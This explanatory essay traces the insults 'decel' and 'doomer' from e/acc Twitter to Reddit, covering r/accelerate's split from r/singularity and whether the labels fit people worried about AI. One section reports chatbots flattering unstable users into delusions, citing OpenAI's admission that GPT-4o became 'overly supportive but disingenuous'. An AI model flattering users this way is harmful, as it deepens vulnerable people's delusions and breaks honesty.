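# "Decel" and "doomer" as insults on r/singularity and r/accelerate

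## What do "decel" and "doomer" mean, and where did they come from?

"Decel" and "doomer" are labels for people who fear artificial intelligence (AI) or want to slow it down. A decel, short for "decelerationist", is someone who supposedly wants to hold technology back. A doomer expects catastrophe, in this setting from AI. Both words are usually insults, although some people accept the label "doomer". The words spread on Twitter (now X) among enthusiasts for fast AI progress and later reached Reddit, where the moderators of one forum for such enthusiasts used them to describe people who were not welcome there.

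The labels lump together people with different concerns. Some people worry about AI risk: they think a system more capable than its makers could pursue goals nobody intended, with human extinction as the worst case. Others want AI development to pause or slow down, whether because of that fear or for other reasons, such as jobs or surveillance. Many people hold both views, but neither implies the other, as two documents from 2023 show.

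In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than a thousand people signed at first, according to Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 essay *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". It contained no request for a pause, and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it while their companies continued developing AI.

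### Effective accelerationism

"Decel" came out of effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), an online movement opposed to both groups. Its members want AI, and technology generally, to develop as fast as possible. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its causes.

The first posts about e/acc date from 31 May 2022. In a tweet quoted in Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, one of four friends announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and another published a newsletter on the idea the same day. On 1 June a third, posting as Beff Jezos, explained e/acc as what happens when machine-learning engineers tire of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google quantum-computing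 engineer, whom Forbes identified in December 2023. He has admitted that his grand announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

He and another founder, the pseudonymous bayeslord, told the story in a Twitter Space (a live audio conversation) with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is an outsider's transcript of it. Jezos said the founders had met in late-night Spaces, bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, and decided to troll the altruists a little. Bayeslord remembered five to twenty people in the room at three or four in the morning. By this account, the label was a joke that went viral because many people already held the beliefs and had no name for them, and writing very little down also helped because it gave critics less to attack.

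e/acc did have an argument behind it, which Beff set out in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. In Beff's account, this process produced life and later intelligence. He treats companies and states as larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it steers resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. He then turns to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. He infers that a society that tolerates more variety in its technologies and firms should adapt faster, and that heavy regulation should slow adaptation by reducing that variety. He concludes that people ought to embrace this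 process and follow the "will of the universe".

A reader replied to the post with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The objection seems fair. A natural tendency toward an outcome does not make that outcome good, and Fisher's theorem is about reproductive success, which is different from human welfare.

The founders do not oppose all work on safety. Asparouhova quotes a post in which bayeslord called such work valuable "reliability engineering" and then wished for "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". They object to policy guided by fear and to control from above, and the two insults correspond roughly to those objections.

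### "Doomer"

"Doomer" is the older word. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, the expected moment when oil production starts to fall for good. Doomers there thought that industrial society would collapse as the oil ran short. Some prepared for it. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website advising readers to eat lower on the food chain, refit their houses and consider not having children. Others gave up, and in September 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew this second type as a cartoon man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette. They took the ending from "boomer", as they did for many similar caricatures.

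The word "doomer" became more widely known through debates about climate change. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe, and commentators used "doomer" in response. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing, arguing that it leads to the same inaction as denying climate change.

Mann complained that doomers get in the way of action. Accelerationists apply the word to people who are demanding action, and it fits them poorly. Someone who signs a letter asking for a six-month pause presumably thinks a pause might help, and so doesn't share the despair of the man in the beanie.

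It is unclear when people first applied "doomer" to AI, but the e/acc founders were using it by March 2023. Jezos then meant something close to the 4chan sense. He described a "doomer rabbit hole" of nihilism that he had climbed out of. He also said talented friends had become "completely doomerpilled" (converted to despair) by reading too much of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, or of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose writing helped start it. He said he had heard of suicides. He offered e/acc as a cure for this mood, with little discussion of whether the doomers' arguments were sound.

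### "Decel"

The long form, *decelerationist*, existed well before e/acc. Wiktionary's earliest quotation is from Jason M. Adams's 2014 book on the Occupy movement, which used the word for followers of thinkers such as E. F. Schumacher, the economist of small-scale living. These followers hoped that a slower pace and local democracy would make global economic structures irrelevant. In a 2022 quotation, Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher of transhumanism, already mocks decelerationists for imagining that everyone could spend their time making pottery in Tuscany. Neither quotation is about fear of AI.

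The first use of "decel" can't be dated. In the notes of July 2022, Beff's opponents are "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can). The phrase has the same meaning as the later pair of insults, but neither "decel" nor "doomer" appears in the notes. The earliest datable use of "decel" is in the Twitter Space with Andreessen, whose transcript is dated 3 March 2023. Jezos spoke there of a "decel psyop" (a campaign of psychological manipulation), introducing the phrase with "we call it". Later a participant named Amjad said, "The problem is the decels," and nobody asked what a decel was.

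So the word must be somewhat older than that conversation. A reasonable guess is that it caught on in the eight months after the July notes, though the founders may have been saying it earlier without writing it down, and the exact wording of the Space relies on what one transcriber heard. The pause letter came out later in the same month as the Space, so "decel" cannot have begun as a name for the people who signed it.

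The insulting sense of "decel" comes from the influence of "incel" or from a blend with it, according to legost.in's *decel*, an entry built on Wiktionary data. An incel, or "involuntary celibate", is a member of an online subculture of men embittered by their lack of sexual partners. Internet users turned the end of the word into a suffix, which Wiktionary's *-cel* dates to the late 2010s. They add it to other words as a joke, as in "wordcel" for someone whose gifts are all verbal. A writer for MEL Magazine thought that even in "wordcel" the suffix showed a certain disillusionment.

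The entry gives no supporting evidence, and one could object that "decel" is just a regular shortening of "deceleration", an origin the same entry also lists. But two related words make the link to "incel" hard to dismiss. Jezos also said "doomercel" in the March 2023 Space. In December of that year, Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, a piece on identity labels in the tech world, listed "safetycels", people who want safety to come first, alongside AI doomers and decels. Neither word contains "-celeration" to shorten, so the ending must come from "incel", and people in this circle clearly liked using it. Most likely "decel" started as an abbreviation and stuck partly because it sounded like an insult they already knew, but what its first user had in mind is unknown.

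### From Twitter to the dictionary

Andreessen told the founders in March 2023 that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist" and wondered aloud whether that made him fully e/acc. By October he was their most powerful ally. On 16 October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which put the Twitter handles of Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". He argued that any deceleration of AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, such as those from car crashes and pandemics, and called these deaths "a form of murder". He also named "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as an enemy.

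Neither "decel" nor "doomer" appears in Marc Andreessen's manifesto, though "deceleration" occurs twice. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people, but he also disparaged "Communists and Luddites". The word "decel" came in through the coverage. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* described a supposed battle between good accelerationists and evil decelerationists, with "decels" in brackets as a gloss. Its writer expected to be called one for the article, and complained that Andreessen had attacked a straw man, since hardly anyone is against technology as such and people disagree instead about who gets to decide what it is for.

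A month later, both words appeared in news coverage of a crisis at OpenAI. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he was back within days. Two days after the dismissal, Fortune published *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023), which reported on Andreessen's posts about the crisis and described him in its headline as furious at the AI "doomer" movement. *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, in the London newspaper City AM, acknowledged that the cause of the sacking was unclear but still presented the affair as a tussle between AI evangelists and "decels", meaning people in favour of regulating AI.

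On 20 November the technology news site TechCrunch ran an explainer of the factions. It described decels sympathetically, saying they still want to build new AI and "they just want to be more careful about it". It cited the pause letter as an example and named Musk as a signatory. In March Jezos had praised Musk as the man trying to repair a culture that was holding technology back, so within nine months Musk had served as an example for each side. The technology critic Molly White wrote in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that accelerationists use "doomers" and "decels" to brush aside anyone who identifies a risk.

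Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), a blog post published on 29 July 2024 that also covered "slop" and "e/acc", used the TechCrunch passage as its usage example for "decel". It defined a decel as someone who believes that AI and other new technologies are developing so fast that they will probably cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow progress down. The post did not warn that the word is an insult. Someone who met it only there might take it for a neutral name, like "monetarist", and be surprised by the reaction when they used it to someone's face.

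### Who counts as a decel

The Cambridge definition is also much narrower than ordinary usage. The dates suggest that "decel" covered other subjects from early on, rather than starting as a word for people who fear AI and spreading later. In the March 2023 Space, the speakers were already complaining about the World Bank, the United Nations and Europe's precautionary principle (the rule that a new technology should be proven safe first). Amjad described decels as typically rich people, isolated from society, who keep basic technology from the poor. Jezos defined them by their desire for control. He repeated the Fisher argument, but used it to blame a kind of person: someone who wants to steer a system from the top has to suppress variety and slow everything down, so decelerating and seeking power are "the same goal".

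The economics blogger Noah Smith applied "decel" furthest from AI, about two weeks before Andreessen's manifesto. In Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, he called it a "derogatory slang word" of the e/acc community and then adopted it. His main examples were opponents of Covid vaccines and of solar power, and he described the anti-nuclear campaign of the 1970s as perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times. AI was his third example, and he thought the main fear about it was job loss. He dismissed extinction as a concern of a few online "rationalists".

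Smith acknowledged that most decels would not see themselves that way. He called them decels because their attitudes worked against progress in practice. Cambridge's test depends instead on what a person believes, and Smith's covers far more people. Someone who opposes solar farms and has never thought about AI is a decel by Smith's test but may well not be one by Cambridge's. One reader replied that they agreed with Smith about most kinds of technological progress but that AI was different, and pointed him to the many computer scientists who had signed the extinction statement. Smith's usage puts this reader in the same category as anti-vaccine campaigners, whose views the reader would reject.

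By the end of 2023 the loose sense of "decel" had become ordinary in newspapers. *Backlash to backlash* (2023), a Gulf Times column of 26 December, used it for anyone "standing in the way of progress". The City AM writer had applied it to President Biden for favouring AI regulation. After Donald Trump returned to office, 404 Media applied it to him in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. The headline's joke is at the accelerationists' expense, since by its account the technology industry had backed Trump to speed things up. In October 2023, a writer at the same outlet had expected to be called a decel.

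## Why did r/accelerate break away from r/singularity, and what part did the labels play?

r/singularity is a Reddit forum about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. In spring 2024 its moderators described a community that studies the creation of superintelligence and expects it in the near future. They also wrote that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity". Concern about how AI turns out was therefore part of the forum's stated purpose, and a member who thought the deliberate action should be a pause could fairly claim to be on topic. The rules asked people to stay relevant, avoid advertising and be respectful. They did not require any opinion about how fast AI should develop.

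The forum's front page from that time, probably late April, lists 22 posts from about one day. One member shared a forecast of human-level AI within the year, and another quoted Sam Altman on curing every disease. A third wanted the law to make conversations with AI as confidential as those with a doctor, and worried about what a state attorney general might do with the logs. The same member expected AI assistants to be very useful and to arrive whatever the downsides, a mix of views that doesn't fit easily into either camp.

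There was also some name-calling. One member asked whether artists and "luddites" angry about AI images would complain less if they received royalties, or were a lost cause. (The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) Neither "decel" nor "doomer" appears in the 22 posts, but that is a small sample, and people may well have used both words in the comments.

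### From 130,000 members to four million

For most of its life r/singularity was small. According to The Hive Index's directory page *About r/singularity*, it gained between 5,000 and 8,000 members in each year from 2013 to 2018, and 42,000 in 2021. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, the forum gained 1.6 million members in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024. The directory has no figure for 2022, but the other years add up to roughly the present total, so the 2023 figure probably includes most of the people who joined in 2022.

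The forum's front page showed about 2.26 million members in spring 2024. Membership had reached 3.81 million by January 2026, when *Subreddits Similar To*, a page from the Reddit monitoring service Notifier, listed the forum with the ones most similar to it. By November 2026 it had roughly 4.0 million members. Growth has slowed a great deal. The forum gained 342,000 members in 2025 and 223,000 in the first eleven months of 2026.

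About 130,000 people joined between 2013 and 2021. Even if all of them stayed, they made up only about 4% of the membership by the end of 2024.

Being outnumbered matters on Reddit because members vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes largely determine what everyone else sees. Newcomers can change a forum just by voting. Joseph Reagle (2025), in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, quotes a user describing something similar on r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge who was in the wrong in a quarrel. That forum had a reputation for attracting teenagers and people in their early twenties, and the user thought more mature opinions sometimes got "downvoted heavily" as a result.

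It is harder to say which way the newcomers pushed r/singularity. People who joined in 2023 because ChatGPT amazed them would have strengthened the enthusiasts, while those who joined because it threatened their jobs would probably have weakened them. The membership figures don't distinguish between these groups, and they also include people who joined but never returned.

The number of members may not determine a forum's tone. University of Alabama's *Reddit Study Shows How Growth, Aging Affect Online Communities* describes research by Elliot Panek and others, which found that as Reddit groups get bigger and older, discussion becomes concentrated among fewer contributors and new contributors are harder to keep. A few hundred persistent posters might therefore matter more than a million silent members. A forum can also keep its character when many newcomers arrive, as NoSleep, a Reddit community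 for horror fiction, seems to have done with the help of well-coordinated moderators and longer-standing members who enforced the norms themselves.

Growth explains how the old enthusiasts could have lost their majority, but the accounts of whether they did, and to whom, come mostly from the people who left.

### How subreddits split

Reddit users can easily break away from a subreddit and form their own. Since January 2008, any user has been able to start one, and its moderators can remove posts and ban people. When someone asked in 2009 why Reddit had both r/ask and r/AskReddit, one popular answer was that "people need their own fiefdom".

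Reagle distinguishes a fork, which complements the original forum, from a split, which competes with it. The founder of r/AmItheAsshole created a fork when he opened r/AmItheButtface for stories that the main forum's rules kept out. r/BORUpdates was a split. In June 2023 the moderators of r/BestofRedditorUpdates, which compiles the sequels to people's stories, gave the forum over to the comedian John Oliver as part of a protest against Reddit's new restrictions on outside software. Some readers wanted their stories back, and within weeks a group of them announced r/BORUpdates, which ended up about a tenth the size of the original.

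Reagle's history also has a closer parallel to the complaint about r/singularity. In 2009 some r/AskReddit users were annoyed that people seeking relationship advice were taking over the forum, and a high-school student started r/relationship_advice for them. r/AskReddit carried on without the advice seekers, whereas the people who moved to r/accelerate were the ones who felt crowded out.

r/accelerate counts as a split in Reagle's terms, since its founders offered it as an alternative to r/singularity. But it is an odd one. Usually a forum's restrictions create the demand for a rival, as *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), an interview study of overlapping subreddits, points out. Fans of the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race*, for example, have a separate forum where they can discuss spoilers. Here the older forum was the permissive one. It let people argue for slowing AI down, and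 the newcomers' selling point was that they would not.

The dispute was also with other users, which may be why the founders of r/accelerate needed only another subreddit and the ordinary powers of a moderator. Some communities have left Reddit altogether because their quarrel was with the company. Reagle's *Community fission*, a set of teaching slides, includes the example of The Motte, a debating forum whose organisers moved to their own servers after complaining that Reddit was removing their members' comments.

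### The founding of r/accelerate

Latin Times (2025) reported that r/accelerate began as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative" to more sceptical technology forums such as r/singularity and r/futurology. This is the clearest published account of why the forum exists, but it is only one sentence in a story about something else. The story does not name the founders or give a founding date. The forum was active by about May 2025, when its moderators announced the bans that had attracted the press. It therefore appeared in the news after r/singularity's two years of fastest growth. That timing fits the idea that growth drove the enthusiasts out but hardly proves it, since the forum could be considerably older than its first press coverage.

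"Sceptical" is also a relative term here. r/singularity could look sceptical to its most enthusiastic members, but its moderators were predicting superintelligence in the near future, which most people in 2024 would have called rather excitable, not sceptical.

A new forum does not necessarily draw people away from the old one. *Science, AskScience, and BadScience* (2016), a study of eight years of Reddit posts and comments, examined pairs of forums with related names, such as r/science and r/AskScience. People who tried the spin-off generally became relatively more active in their home forum afterwards. The result varied with the kind of pair and with how active the person had been before, and the researchers left forums born from disagreement for later work. Still, Reddit lets people belong to both forums, so many members of r/accelerate may have kept using r/singularity.

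### From insult to admission rule

People on Twitter used "decel" to dismiss others, who could still reply. Moderators who put the word in a forum's community description, the short public text where they state who is welcome, can also remove people they call decels.

Notifier's list of forums similar to r/singularity contains two descriptions that use "decel" this way. One, from a forum with 30,911 members, begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and describes a techno-accelerationist and "AI Maximalist" community. The other, from a forum with 125 members, begins "No decels or neutrals allowed" and offers an alternative to r/singularity, r/technology, r/futurology and r/artificial, which it says had become "overpopulated" with some group of people. Notifier cuts the text off before the group is named, but the opening makes it fairly clear that it means decels.

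Notifier also leaves out the forums' names, so neither description can be attributed to r/accelerate with certainty. r/accelerate is probably the larger forum. The larger forum's self-description matches the name, and r/accelerate had banned over a hundred people for one kind of post in 2025, so it is unlikely to have had only 125 members the following January. The main evidence against this is that the smaller forum's wording is very close to the Latin Times account of how r/accelerate began. Perhaps the smaller forum borrowed its text from r/accelerate, or both used the same stock phrases.

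If the guess is right, r/accelerate had less than 1% of r/singularity's membership in January 2026, a much smaller share than r/BORUpdates took from its parent subreddit.

The smaller forum's rule is stricter. The larger forum's moderators say that they "exclude anyone advocating" something, but the sentence breaks off there in Notifier's list. The word "advocating" suggests that they judge people by what they argue for. Someone who worries about AI risk but opposes a pause could perhaps pass that test, whereas someone who wants a pause because of unemployment could not. The smaller forum's moderators also exclude neutral people, even if they never argue for a slowdown.

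"Doomer" appears in neither description, at least in the part that Notifier shows. This makes some sense if the moderators care more about the policies members argue for than about what members expect to happen. But the moderators still have to decide who counts as a decel, and people use the word so loosely that many cases are unclear. Moderators might disagree, for example, about whether a member who supports safety testing before release is a decel.

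There is still a reasonable case for such a rule. r/singularity's moderators call it an "epistemic community", a political science term for a network of experts who share assumptions about how something works and what counts as evidence. Such a forum can treat some questions as settled and discuss the details. People who want to discuss how to speed up drug discovery with AI may not want to argue in every thread about whether AI should exist. Those who disagree can still go to r/singularity, which is far larger.

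Members of a forum with this rule can't learn much there about whether acceleration is a good idea, since the people most likely to object have gone. The remaining members agree partly because of who the moderators let in. The "neutrals" rule makes this worse, because the best way to test whether an argument is persuasive is to try it on someone who could be persuaded either way.

### The delusion bans

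404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported in 2025 that the moderators of r/accelerate had also been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery with a chatbot, or had "created a god or become a god". A moderator put the number at over 100 and said there had been an increase that month. According to Latin Times, some of those banned said they had unlocked "spiritual truths" or built "recursive AI".

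The moderators blamed the software as well as the users. One called large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery) and complained that AI was charming unstable people "in a very unhealthy way". They named the posts after "Neural Howlround", a term from a self-published paper on feedback loops in AI. OpenAI had admitted that its model GPT-4o had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users and had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

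The moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI forum, said publicly that a current AI product was harming people. Out of context, the complaint could have come from someone worried about AI risk. But the moderators did not conclude that anyone should slow AI down, so by their own standard they weren't decels. The episode suggests that r/accelerate tolerates quite harsh criticism of AI as long as it doesn't become an argument for delay.

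Being in favour of AI was not enough to stay on r/accelerate. The moderators also excluded people who thought they had met a god in ChatGPT, who were, if anything, more enthusiastic than the moderators. In excluding both groups, the moderators seem to want a conversation among people who expect AI to transform the world and can discuss this without opposing or worshipping it. Excluding AI's opponents may have made it more necessary to exclude its worshippers. In a forum with more sceptics, other members might have told someone who claimed to be a demigod that the chatbot was flattering him, leaving less for the moderators to do. This is speculation, and r/singularity may have had just as many such posts.

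The figure of 100 is the moderators' own count, based on their judgments of strangers' mental health from what they had written online. The moderators called these people "schizoposters", which is not a diagnosis. There is no comparable published figure for how many people they have banned as decels, so it is unclear whether the admission rule leads to mass expulsions or only keeps out the occasional troll.

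### Why the threads are hard to check

The evidence about the labels on Reddit therefore comes mainly from moderators' public descriptions. Dated threads in which one member calls another a decel or a doomer, and the other replies, would be more useful. Such threads very likely exist, given how common the words became elsewhere, but the published record includes none in a form that would show how often people use the words or how the targets respond.

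Reddit itself is part of the difficulty. Reagle notes that its pages, unlike Wikipedia's, have no revision history, and that users can't search by date. Posts and comments carry dates, but the descriptions and rules in a forum's sidebar do not. So even a complete copy of an admission rule would not show when the moderators wrote it, or whether they added the word "decel" later. Reagle had to piece together his own history from old data collections, interviews with moderators and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores saved web pages but had sparse coverage of sidebars.

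Reddit's data has since become harder to access. In 2023 Reddit restricted the interface that outside software used to read its data, and Pushshift, the archive behind much of the research on the site, shut down. It later returned in a limited form for moderators only. *29 posts tagged “reddit”*, from the programmer Simon Willison's blog, records that by July 2024 Google was the only search engine that still worked on Reddit. It also records that in August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Wayback Machine from saving anything but the site's homepage, which would exclude posts, comments and user profiles.

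Reddit's stated reason was that AI companies had been taking its data from the archive. Their data collection has thus made it harder to find out how people on Reddit argued about AI. If a thread from after August 2025 is deleted, a screenshot may be the only evidence that it existed, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the screenshot is real. Earlier threads are easier to check if someone saved them.

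### r/singularity after the split

One reader's account from 2026 suggests that r/singularity had not become a forum of sceptics, as we would expect if the enthusiasts had simply left and the sceptics had stayed. In *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a review of one month on the forum for the newsletter The Lurk Report, a writer who signs as Chimph recalled that people often described the old fight there as accelerationists versus sceptics. Chimph thought that it now "felt messier" and that members were arguing over the evidence itself.

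Robots were the biggest subject that month, with 26 posts and more than 8,700 comments, after a robot beat the human record for a half-marathon. Some commenters were unimpressed by the demonstrations, including one who was tired of acrobatics and wanted to see a robot doing laundry and folding clothes. Impatience for useful robots explains that comment at least as well as hostility to AI does, though someone looking for decels might have taken it for hostility. Others disagreed about whether an AI-assisted mathematical result should change their forecasts. In a thread on basic income, one commenter argued that cash payments would not be enough if twenty people owned everything, and proposed wider ownership of the world's companies. Someone with that worry about who benefits from AI can still want it to develop as fast as possible.

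## What do the people so labelled object to, and are they right?

People called decels or doomers often object that the words misdescribe them. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, is the best-known example. In August 2023 he told someone who had called doomerism "primitive" that he was a doomer and also "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. He compared such an AI to a spiked pit trap that people must avoid on the way to progress. Vice collected his posts that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and made Shear interim chief executive for a few days.

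Marc Andreessen had spent the weekend of the dismissal sharing posts that framed it as a victory for "safetyists", "doomers" and "decels". Shear wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without its support for commercialising OpenAI's models. That condition is hard to reconcile with the idea that doomers dislike technology.

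Accelerationists can reply that the words still describe a real disagreement over policy. Shear accepted "doomer" for himself, and in a chart he posted that November he used it for people who want to "slow down capabilities research", the work that makes AI more powerful, as distinct from "safetyists", who want regulation that requires safety and prevents bias. He had said that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, a pause would mean 0, and he wanted 1 or 2. He was enthusiastic about all other technologies, but he wanted to slow the one accelerationists care about most by 80 to 90%. In a forum about AI, "decel" is a rude but accurate word for Shear, unless people use it to mean that he opposes progress in general.

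"Doomer" is harder to defend as a description, because many people use it for a prediction, whereas in Shear's chart it referred to a policy. It could mean someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and wants AI development to stop, or someone who puts it at 80% and thinks stopping is hopeless.

*e/acc towards what?*, a short web essay, makes a different complaint. It rejects the label "decel" altogether, arguing for much faster progress and disagreeing with e/acc only about what to accelerate towards. An accelerationist could fairly answer that the essay names no destination, and that people who block a technology can nearly always claim to favour some better one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more definite proposal in late 2023. He called it d/acc, with the "d" standing for "defensive" among other things, and argued for speeding up technologies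 that protect people, such as defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. Someone with this view might want slower progress on the largest AI models and faster progress on vaccines, so neither "decel" nor "accelerationist" describes the position well.

### Four people and two labels

The labels also lump together people who disagree with each other. Suppose that four people want to join a forum that excludes decels.

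One of them fears that advanced AI could kill everyone and wants every other technology to develop faster. "Doomer" fits her in the usual loose sense. "Decel" fits if she wants AI slowed down, as Shear does. It doesn't fit if she only wants more research on making AI safe, although plenty of people would probably call her a decel anyway.

Some signers of the 2023 pause letter build AI for a living, including Elon Musk, who co-founded the AI company xAI. "Decel" literally describes such a signer, at least for the six months of the proposed pause. "Doomer" may not, because people can want a pause out of concern about jobs or propaganda without expecting a catastrophe.

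A person can consistently support a general slowdown and keep building AI until one happens, though an accelerationist might call this hypocritical. AI companies face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race ahead whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leading AI builders in this position and reported that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

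By 2026 many people building AI were at least considering slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help create the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Willison recorded 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted the option of slowing AI down, which is a weaker request than asking for a slowdown now, so calling them decels stretches the word.

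"Doomer" is the wrong word for an artist who opposes image generators, since the artist may have no opinion about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. "Decel" fits in the loose sense of someone who stands in the way of a technology. But if the artist objects that companies trained their models on artists' work without permission, consent and payment might settle the complaint without slowing AI development.

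The last group thinks AI is overhyped. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, takes roughly this position, describing a "blasé Boomer" who stands apart from both doomers and boosters. Neither "doomer" nor "decel" fits this group, because someone who doubts that AI will transform the world has little reason to fear that AI will end it, and may see nothing worth slowing down.

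So a rule against decels would exclude Shear, who thinks AI could be the most important technology ever built, and admit the sceptic, who thinks the forum's members are fooling themselves. The rule is an odd choice if the moderators want members who take the singularity seriously.

Shear made a similar distinction in Segan's *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, an interview published after he left OpenAI. In his view, the original e/acc supporters and the AI-risk worriers largely agree about what AI will become but disagree about whether it would be bad if AI replaced humanity. He put techno-optimists such as Andreessen in a separate group, who want to go fast because they think AI is not that big a deal. This seems a little unfair to Andreessen, who expects AI to save a great many lives. Still, the general point holds, because you can't reliably infer what people expect of AI from how fast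 they want it developed, or the reverse.

### The alliances keep shifting

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a dispute among people on the supposed decel side. The pause letter, its supporters' best-known document, drew more than 30,000 signatures, but researchers who work on the social harms of AI denounced it. They thought it gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. An accelerationist could still call both groups decels, since both want more regulation.

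The paper is mainly about the quarrel between those two groups, and it lists e/acc and d/acc among many further identities. Bristow and colleagues mainly argue that people differ on too many questions to fit into two camps. People disagree, for example, about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether it is dangerous to release models that anyone can download and modify. These examples are enough to refute the claim that there are only two sides. But the paper doesn't survey how common each combination of views is, so it doesn't show how often a two-sided label would mislead someone.

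In November 2026 an unusual alliance formed against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports on the "MisAnthropic Statement", whose signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They include Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder who posts as Beff Jezos; Émile Torres, a prominent critic of accelerationism; and Gary Marcus, a researcher who doubts that large language models can lead to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, promoted the new statement.

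They had different reasons. Verdon worries that Anthropic will gain power by getting governments to impose safety requirements on its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had in fact called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Many of the safety advocates who signed would presumably welcome such a mechanism, but object that Anthropic does not live up to its own warnings.

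Dellinger joked that accelerationists do support some slowdowns. That goes too far, since the passage he quotes attacks one company and contains no call to slow AI down. He also thought the text was vague enough for almost anyone to sign, so the alliance is weak evidence of deeper agreement. It is still a reason not to treat accelerationists and doomers as always opposed.

The accelerationists' best answer to this is that political labels always lump people together. Voters with little in common can elect the same government, and someone who opposes a policy has to deal with everyone who supports it, whatever their motives. This is reasonable when the people support the same policy, but often they don't. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports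 it. An accelerationist who uses "decel" for both the institute and an artist worried about copyright is confusing separate demands, because the artist could get everything she wanted on copyright without bringing that ban any closer.

### Arguments about character

"Decel" and "doomer" also let people judge someone's character instead of answering their argument. Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay, which used "decel" for opponents of vaccines, solar power and AI, is a more thoughtful case than most. Smith answered the opponents of Covid vaccines with evidence that the vaccines worked, and he conceded that people could reasonably criticise vaccine mandates or the rushed approval process. He gave no comparable answer to the fear that AI will take people's jobs, but he could still dismiss AI's critics because he had grouped them with people he had refuted. He also attributed decel movements to social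 unrest, resentment and anxiety about status. These may be real causes, but a person can be anxious about status and still be right about AI.

One of Smith's readers thought that labels had already backfired in the vaccine debate. The reader wrote that the reasonable criticisms Smith now conceded were dismissed as anti-vaccine when people first made them, and that the refusal to discuss them made people more suspicious. This is only one commenter's impression, but it describes a plausible way for an insult to strengthen the movement it targets.

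Shear made a broader version of this complaint to Segan. He called labels "rallying flags for tribes" and argued that people often choose the label first and work out their policy beliefs later. That was why he kept both e/acc and the pause symbol out of his Twitter profile. He had called himself a doomer a few months earlier, so he was evidently willing to accept the label in one conversation without wanting to be known by it.

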